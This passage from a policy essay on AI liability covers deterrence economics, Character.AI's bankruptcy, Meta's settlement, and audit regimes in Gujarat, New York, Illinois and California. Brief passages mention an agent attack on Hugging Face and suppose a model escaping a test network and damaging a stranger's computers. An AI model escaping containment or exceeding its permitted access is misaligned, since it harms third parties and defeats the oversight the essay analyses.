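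### Fault or strict liability

Supporters of fault-based rules say these rules protect innovation. Under negligence, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution owes nothing, so it can release a useful product without fearing claims over harm it could not have prevented. Matthias's lung-cancer program might never reach rural clinics if its makers had to pay for every false alarm. The British government has some sympathy with this concern, since the Law Commission's terms of reference, as Freshfields note, make promoting innovation a consideration in the review.

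The best reply is that fault-based rules leave the cost of an accident with the patient, who was no more careless than the developer and is usually less able to afford it. A developer can spread the cost over millions of customers by charging each slightly more.

A second argument for fault is that it gives companies a standard to follow, whereas under strict liability they know only that they will pay. This argument doesn't help either side much, because neither "reasonable care" nor "defect" is very clear. The lawyers in IMDA's group found it difficult to say what reasonable care requires for agents, and the Law Commission reports that judges' approach to "defect" remains uncertain almost 40 years after the 1987 Act.

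Strict liability only partly solves the problem of evidence, which its supporters often raise first. The Wans can't see how OpenAI tested GPT-4o or who decided that the tests were good enough. Under strict liability they wouldn't need to, but they would still have to prove defect and causation, which can be just as technical. The Law Commission found few reported cases under the 1987 Act and signs that claimants had serious difficulty proving both. Disclosure orders and presumptions address this problem more directly, and Italy has shown that a country can add them to a system based on fault.

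The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made another argument, that the cost of an accident should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. For advice to patients, this is usually the developer. A company such as OpenAI can change a model once for everybody, but otherwise millions of people would have to check each answer with a doctor.

In the linen case, though, the hotel chain could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, by restricting the agent's login. If the law made only developers strictly liable, deployers would have less reason to take such precautions. It therefore makes sense to combine strict liability for developers whose products injure consumers with fault-based liability for the businesses that deploy those products. The EU directive and Italy's decree together come close to this.

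The choice between negligence and product liability matters less when an AI system behaves in a way nobody had seen before. A developer that could not have foreseen the behaviour is not negligent. Under the EU directive, it also escapes liability if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The main difference is that the directive puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the test results and logs, while negligence law requires the victim to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The Law Commission provisionally proposes to keep the British version of this defence, so under either system the first person harmed by an undiscoverable fault would probably bear the loss.

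## When the threat of damages changes a company's behaviour

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the standard model of this effect. The model also shows when the threat of damages fails to deter companies, which is often when the possible harm is largest.

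### Shavell's accident model

A firm spends an amount *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm worth *L*. Counting the precautions and the expected harm together, the risk costs society

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes bears this whole cost, so it will choose the *x* that minimizes the sum, which is also the best choice for everyone else. It keeps spending as long as each extra dollar removes more than a dollar of expected harm.

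Suppose an AI developer could spend $5 million on extra tests before releasing a model, and the tests would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. (All these figures are invented.) The developer compares two totals:

Without the tests: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million

With the tests: $5 million + 1% × $1 billion = $15 million

The tests cost $5 million and prevent $10 million in expected harm, so a fully liable developer runs them. Nobody has to tell it which tests to choose. Much of liability's appeal is that the developer, which knows its system best, has a financial reason to look for the cheapest way to make it safer.

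Suppose that victims can trace the harm and win in only 30% of cases. The tests then save the developer 30% of $10 million, or $3 million, so it doesn't buy them. The hotel chain passed up the safer login for the same reason.

A court could make up for the cases that escape by multiplying the damages in the others by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The developer would owe $3.33 billion whenever it lost, and the tests would again be worth buying:

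0.3 × (2% − 1%) × $3.33 billion ≈ $10 million

Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky defended punitive damages on roughly this ground in 1998. Courts rarely calculate them this way and would struggle to, because nobody knows how often injurers escape liability.

The model also assumes that the developer knows the odds. A manager who believes the tests would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% expects them to save only $500,000 in damages, and refuses to run them even under full liability. The threat of damages makes a company act on its own estimate of the danger, and a company in a hurry to release an AI model may well underestimate it.

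### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it may cause, and Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer can pay only $100 million towards a larger harm, and running tests would lower the chance of that harm by one percentage point. The tests reduce the developer's expected payment by only $1 million, so if they cost more than that, it saves money by skipping them.

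| The developer's situation | Expected saving from the tests | Does it spend the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Always held liable, can pay in full | $10 million | Yes |
| Held liable in 30% of cases, can pay in full | $3 million | No |
| Held liable in 30% of cases, damages multiplied by 1/0.3, can pay in full | $10 million | Yes |
| Always held liable, can pay $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Held liable in 30% of cases, damages multiplied by 1/0.3, can pay $100 million | $0.3 million | No |

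Multiplying the damages doesn't change the incentives of a developer that already can't pay the ordinary amount. If courts catch the developer 30% of the time, no award, however large, makes the tests worth paying for unless it has more than $1.67 billion in assets.

The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, the developer pays for an accident whether or not it ran the tests, so it buys them only if 1% of its assets exceeds $5 million, meaning it has more than $500 million. Under negligence, a developer that ran the tests may owe nothing, while one that skipped them has a 2% chance of losing everything, so assets above $250 million are enough. A fault-based rule can therefore make a poorer company act carefully, provided the court knows that a careful company would have run the tests. This is a reason not to rely on strict liability alone, though neither rule would lead a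 developer with $100 million to run the tests.

The problem grows with the size of the harm. If the accident would cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the tests are worth $1 billion to society, but the developer with $100 million still saves only $1 million by running them, so it refuses. Richer companies reach the same limit when the harm is larger. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so managers would rationally treat a disaster ten times worse as costing their company the same.

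Owners can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose by putting the risky work in a small company and taking the profits out. Governments can require such companies to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance, or regulate their precautions directly.

### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Some AI risks are uninsurable, meaning that the harm would be too large for the developer or any insurer to pay. The threat of damages after the event can't deter developers from taking these risks. But the same fault may first cause a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts add punitive damages in that case to reflect the larger risk the developer ran.

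A simplified version fits the example. Suppose the fault that the tests would catch also causes small accidents, each doing $2 million of damage, and that the tests would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%. In the $1 billion accident the developer would pay $100 million and leave $900 million unpaid. Without the tests, the expected unpaid harm is 2% of $900 million, or $18 million. A small accident happens 20% of the time, so to collect $18 million on average the court must add

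$18 million / 0.2 = $90 million

to the ordinary damages of $2 million. The tests would now save the developer

1% × $100 million + 10% × $92 million = $10.2 million

This equals the whole reduction in expected harm from both kinds of accident. The developer buys the tests and can afford the $92 million if a small accident happens anyway.

Proof would be difficult because the jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The punitive damages would be $900 million if the jury accepted an estimate of 20% from the plaintiff's expert, but $9 million if it accepted 0.2% from the developer's expert. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk has to rest on such estimates, including a licensing scheme. A court would at least make its estimate after an accident had revealed something about the system. That is partly fair, but a jury can't revise a bad estimate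 later, as a regulator can.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, a requirement Weil would have to remove. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and the award in the example is 45 times the ordinary damages. The Miami jury's punitive award against Tesla was less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered potential harm, and in 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, which would include the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe. Weil looks to legislatures as well as judges to change the rules. A statute would give companies fair warning, which is one of the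 Court's concerns, but it couldn't override the Constitution.

Fear of damages can also keep useful products off the market, a problem known as over-deterrence. Sam Altman has said that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, according to an editorial carried by DT Next. Weil answers that a system worth releasing should be able to pay for the harm it causes others. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, governments can subsidise those directly instead of excusing the harm. This works well if juries set awards at about the right size. If awards are regularly ten times too high, developers will abandon models that would have done more good than harm.

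A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a $1 million filter prevented every $2 million accident but left the chance of the $1 billion one at 2%. The filter would save the developer $18.4 million, far more than the tests would. Weil anticipates this and would make awards larger where the precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. But the developer has to predict that judgment years ahead. An extra $90 million in damages is also a strong reason to conceal a small accident.

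The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like a candidate, since it harmed one company and suggested what similar agents might do elsewhere. If a system's first serious failure is a catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages. Weil accepts that other kinds of regulation are needed alongside liability.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

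Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a sale or reorganisation. Mint reports that the company put its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. An award the size of the $243 million verdict against Tesla would have been more than twice its assets.

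Character.AI's accounts suggest that its running costs, rather than the lawsuits, brought it down. Between January and August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report on a declaration by the chief executive. That is about $9.5 million a month, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so the company would have lost more than $4 million a month even if nobody had sued it.

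Its total losses were $8–9 million a month, so everything else, including lawyers, probably cost no more than about $5 million a month. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Those potential liabilities may have hurt it more than its legal bills did, because investors are unlikely to put money into a company that might owe it all to claimants. But the company was already running out of cash, so it had little left to lose from a verdict, and in Shavell's model such a firm has little reason to take care.

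Much of the company's value had gone elsewhere before the bankruptcy. In 2024 Google licensed its technology and rehired its two founders for about $2.7 billion, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and much of that money went to shareholders. Then Disney recruited 66 of the remaining 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Disney offered only $20 million for a licence to the technology, so it valued the people at nine times as much. Creditors can't sell an AI company's engineers the way they can sell an oil company's wells. Nobody has shown that either deal was meant to defeat the families' claims. Bankruptcy courts can reverse some earlier transfers, but generally only if the company was close to insolvent and received too little in return, or intended to cheat its creditors.

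Representatives of 41 states objected that Disney's hiring had discouraged other bidders. The judge let the sale go ahead. Disney and the former employees had negotiated a release from legal claims, but the judge did not approve it.

The auction ended in early December. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid at more than $32 million, of which only $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won its licence and certain Character.ai legal claims for the $20 million it had offered. Both sales still needed the judge's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) notes that investors had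 valued the whole business at $1 billion three years earlier.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, in the words of *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On those terms, the families can't pursue the new owner for what the chatbots did before the sale and can claim only from the sale proceeds. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the low end of the company's estimate of its liabilities. Secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy would be paid first, and the families would share what remains with the other ordinary creditors.

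Some of these families thought they had already settled after Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle five private cases. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that those settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The amounts are secret. The bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google, and those claims are probably the families' best hope of being paid in full. Insurance might also help if Character.AI had enough of it.

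The lawsuits may still have made the product safer. Character.AI restricted open-ended chats for minors after parents sued, though too late for Garcia's son. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company at the time, so it is hard to say how much the threat of damages contributed.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every American state that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had hidden the dangers. Meta could easily afford the settlement. The money consists of penalties paid to the states rather than damages paid to injured children, but it should affect the company's incentives in much the same way.

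Meta's settlement with US states is worth up to $18 billion over ten years according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*, but up to $17 billion according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that about $12.7 billion is to go to the states, and that the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar measures and payments.

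Even the full $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day. That gives little sign of a company in trouble, though it doesn't prove the penalty was cheap, because investors may have expected something worse. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm. Hindustan Times reports that Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the deal.

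Whether $1.8 billion a year would deter Meta depends on how much the disputed features earn, which is not public. If they brought in 2% of its revenue, about $4 billion a year, a company that cared only about money would keep them and pay. Meta's settlement with the states, which needed a court's approval, removes that option by requiring changes to the product. It sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and blocks their access from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop displaying the number of likes on minors' posts and hire an independent auditor who can speak to the attorneys general.

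These terms change Meta's product more directly than the payments do. They took three years of litigation, which Meta could fund easily and Character.AI could not. Individuals and school districts are still suing Meta, which will have the money to pay them if they win.

### Evidence that liability makes people more careful

The editorial in DT Next says lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they do business. These companies did change, but regulators were also pressing most of them, so the histories can't show how much of the change the lawsuits caused. Economists have looked for cases in which otherwise similar people faced different liability rules.

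For decades, active-duty service members could not sue over bad treatment in American military hospitals, while their relatives, treated in the same hospitals, could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared the two groups in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). They found that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable difference in how those patients fared. So the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to provide more care, but the extra care seems to have done patients little good.

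Other evidence from medicine is more favourable. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Avoidable complications in hospitals gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. The two studies are compatible, because fear of a lawsuit could lead a surgeon both to order an unnecessary scan and to count the sponges before closing a wound.

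Research on drivers is less settled. In the 1970s several American states adopted no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and victims have less right to sue. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that this increased fatal accidents, by up to 15% in the states that restricted lawsuits most. A later RAND study by David Loughran found no effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they may die in them. An AI developer's staff are rarely in physical danger from their own product, so liability might matter more to them than to drivers, but nobody has measured this.

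Nuclear power has too few accidents for a statistical study, but Japan's experience is instructive because its law made operators strictly liable without limit. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant was designed to withstand. The company did not build defences against it. After the disaster in 2011 TEPCO could not pay the compensation alone, and the state took control of the company to keep it going. Although TEPCO's legal liability was unlimited, its shareholders could lose only what they had invested. Shavell's model predicts that this would weaken the company's incentive to take precautions, but one bad decision doesn't prove that it was the reason TEPCO built no defences.

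The most direct test of the judgment-proof problem comes from Texas oil and gas. Small drilling companies there could pollute a site, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean it up. Texas then began requiring them to back their obligations with a bond or similar guarantee. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that after this change many of the smallest companies closed, pollution by small producers fell substantially, and production shifted to larger companies with better environmental records.

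## Auditors, evaluators and insurers as checks on AI companies

Auditors, evaluators and insurers check on AI companies before anything goes wrong. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, an evaluator tests what a model can do, and an insurer decides whether to cover the company and at what price. The insurer has a reason to check carefully because it normally loses money if it misses a problem. Whoever guarantees a Texas driller's bond has a similar reason to look at the driller's record first, since they may have to pay if the driller leaves a mess. Auditors and evaluators have a weaker incentive because they often work for the company they are checking and may lose money if they report a problem.

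### Five questions to ask about an audit

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety policy to test each new model for hacking ability, and to keep a dangerous one from customers until certain safeguards are ready. Before anyone can check that promise, somebody has to appoint and pay an auditor. She then needs access to the test results, the record of the decision to release, and the staff who made it. To repeat the tests, she also needs the model itself, perhaps with its safeguards switched off.

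An auditor compares what she finds with a standard, which could be a law, a technical norm or the company's own policy. Her report may then go to the company's managers, a regulator or the public. If she finds that the company broke its promise, it may be fined, delay a release or face no consequences.

An audit can be useless if the auditor has too little access or the company sets the standard. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model, as a customer can, may miss behaviour that the developer's engineers could find quickly. A company that writes the standard for its own audit can make it easy to meet. In Bovens's terms, an auditor is seldom a forum, because she usually can't impose consequences herself and instead supplies facts to a body that can.

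The choice of who appoints and pays deserves the most suspicion. Imagine an audit firm that makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If an honest, damaging report would lose it the client, honesty costs $5 million. A false report might have a 2% chance of discovery, and discovery might destroy a business worth $50 million, so lying has an expected cost of only

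2% × $50 million = $1 million

An audit firm that cared only about money would lie. If a public body chose the auditor instead of the company, honesty would cost the firm nothing. If someone also rechecked a fifth of the firm's work, and each recheck exposed any lie, the expected cost of lying would rise to $10 million. All these figures are invented. Economists have tested almost exactly this change on real auditors, but the auditors were inspecting factories rather than AI companies.

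### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper even before the experiment. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

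In practice, almost nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

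- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

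Towards the end, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, which showed how honest ordinary audits were.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

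"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system apparently favored this range because it made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. They reported only 7% of dust readings as over the limit, while the engineers put the share at 59%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

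Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of this difference came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the strongest incentive to cut, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

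The result depends heavily on those penalties, since honest reports to a regulator that never acted would presumably have reduced pollution much less. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

Duflo and her colleagues tested the four parts as a single package, so nobody knows which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomized.

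The result probably carries over to AI only in part. A second evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model writes working malware, much as a second engineer can measure the same chimney. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so rechecking those judgements would expose fewer false reports. Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms to choose from. If only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, assigning them at random achieves less, because a developer will soon be assigned the same ones again.

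### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required AI audits for longer than anywhere else. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The employer chooses and pays the auditor.

The main calculation is an impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is

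30% / 40% = 0.75

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.2 complies once it publishes the figure, though that figure may be good evidence for a discrimination claim.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave most practical decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Audits normally use historical data from the tool's use, so an auditor can depend heavily on records an employer supplies. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of that data and the range of groups covered among the law's problems. Both work for Eticas, which sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in wider audits.

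Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other 373 employers without audit reports didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and leaves each employer to decide whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or has one and chose not to disclose it, which the researchers call "null compliance".

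The city could investigate, but it has relied largely on complaints. A December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. The department's staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

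Applicants rejected by a program seldom know that it exists, so complaints are a poor way to find violations. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts separately. Local Law 144 therefore fails because employers have had little reason to expect a penalty, whereas the threat of one was strong in Gujarat.

### Illinois's annual audits

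In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the companies that train the most advanced models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement the biggest difference between the Illinois act and similar laws in California and New York. The requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits begin in 2028, unless Congress overrides such state laws first.

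Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state's Senate passed it, the developer appoints and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious ways of buying a favorable audit. They don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report, and the threat of replacement corrupted audits in Gujarat. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep a client, which Gujarat did even under its old system, and it doesn't require a second team to recheck audits.

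The auditor's access looks better, since she can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her note-taking. These limits make sense for documents about bioweapons, but they are an inconvenience when she reviews other material.

The standard that auditors apply is the weakest part of Illinois's audit requirement. The signed law, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires each developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, including following its own framework.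 The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promised two days of testing would pass if it carried them out.

Such an audit would still be worth having. Companies do break their own policies under commercial pressure, and a signed report from a named auditor, which must list and explain material deviations, makes that harder to hide.

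The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions but has to describe and justify them. A bad report triggers no automatic penalty, so the attorney general would have to bring a case. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

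### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related California laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any AI company to undergo an audit.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings. It must stay free of the company's control, and the agency's procedures for suspending or removing organisations must take conflicts of interest into account.

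An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers in injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified them. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits this safe harbour and provides only that an audit under one of the scheme's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show its audit to the jury, but the plaintiff can still explain why it missed the problem.

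Without a safe harbour from lawsuits, developers have little reason to volunteer for certification. But that protection would make a certificate extremely valuable, and developers would look for whichever organisation granted it most readily. Auditors in Gujarat sold false reports even when their clients gained only a year of easier treatment by the regulator. Attaching immunity to a certificate would be reckless until someone other than the developer chooses the certifier.

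The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of AI companies' compliance with California law must first join a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't audit their own work, and can't assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a substantial part in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and their employees may report misconduct to the state. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on reports and independence.

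Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The signed law bans this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer can write a lenient report to impress it, then apply once the audit ends. Under the law, reasonable pay from the client isn't in itself a conflict of interest. The report goes to the client, and there is no general duty to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

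### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he proposed, among other measures, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

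An evaluator working inside an AI company could see problems that an annual auditor would learn about too late. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, was over within days. Someone working with the engineers might have asked beforehand whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet.

Working closely with a company can also bias an evaluator. Duflo and her colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to keep teams of its own examiners inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had public salaries and legal authority,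 while an AI evaluator who enters by invitation has neither, and the company can withdraw the invitation.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. A signatory that appoints a weak auditor, or none, therefore risks little beyond bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which can harm a company but doesn't give an auditor a standard to apply.

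The table puts the five questions to each of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays? | What access? | Which standard? | Who reads the report? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | Mostly past data on the tool's use | A calculation with no pass mark | The public, in summary | Small fines for having no audit; none for a bad score |
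| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The act and the developer's own framework | The public and state officials, with redactions | A possible lawsuit by the attorney general |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Whatever the company agrees to | Standards that the state identifies, or others in wide use | The company | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
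| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless it gives up that choice | Potentially the widest | No legal standard | No reader fixed by law | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord | The company, unless it gives up that choice | No legal right of access | No legal standard | No reader fixed by law | No legal penalty |

No legislature or company has yet copied the central feature of the Gujarat reform, an auditor whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays, although doing so would not be difficult. Illinois could collect a fee from each large developer, assign auditors from an approved list, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask an outside body to do the same without waiting for a law.

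### When the tester becomes someone to blame

Hiring an outside tester adds another party that can be blamed. Meta has already blamed Irregular, a security company it used as a testing contractor.

Suppose a contractor tests a developer's model for hacking ability, and the model escapes the test network and damages a stranger's computers. The developer says the contractor left the network open, and the contractor says the developer supplied a model without safeguards and never mentioned how persistent it was. Both may be right, but the owner of the computers can't see the evidence that would settle it. Without the contractor, she would have had one defendant with an obvious duty instead of two with reason to blame each other.

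American law often makes the victim's position worse, because a company generally isn't liable for the negligence of an independent contractor it chose with reasonable care. There are exceptions, including one for abnormally dangerous activities. If courts put hacking tests in that category, a developer could not escape liability by hiring a specialist to run them. Legislators could also make the developer liable to the victim and let it seek a contribution from the contractor, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for manufacturers and their component suppliers.

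If nothing goes wrong during the test but the released model later does harm, the developer can say that independent experts examined it. Their examination proves little about whether the developer took reasonable care if they had ten days with an earlier version and no say over the release. A report that lists what the evaluators could not examine, as AB 1405 requires of registered auditors, makes this excuse harder to use.

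### What an insurer can do

An insurer that must pay for a client's accidents wants fewer of them. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to examine its clients' boilers because explosions cost it money.

Insurance can also make clients careless, which economists call moral hazard. The developer in the earlier example could spend $5 million on tests to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose it buys full cover from an insurer that can't see whether it ran the tests and charges every client $20 million. The tests now save the developer nothing, so it skips them.

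If the insurer can check, it can charge $20 million without the tests and $10 million with them. The developer then saves $10 million in premiums by spending $5 million, and runs the tests. Or the insurer can leave the first part of any loss, the deductible *D*, with the developer. The tests reduce the developer's own expected loss by 1% of *D*, so it buys them if

1% × *D* > $5 million, or *D* > $500 million

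Few companies would want a policy with a deductible that large, so insurers would have to rely mainly on inspection and pricing to limit risk. These tools can also help when a developer has too little money to pay damages, because the insurer still has money to lose.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to prevent losses than theory predicts. An insurer that pays for research into safer practice can't keep competitors from using the results. It can also protect itself more cheaply by raising premiums or narrowing coverage.

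### The exclusions of 2026

Many insurers have narrowed their cover for harm involving AI. Verisk, a data company, writes standard policy wording that much of the American insurance industry uses. Since January 2026 it has offered optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy against injuring someone or damaging property. One clause excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury.

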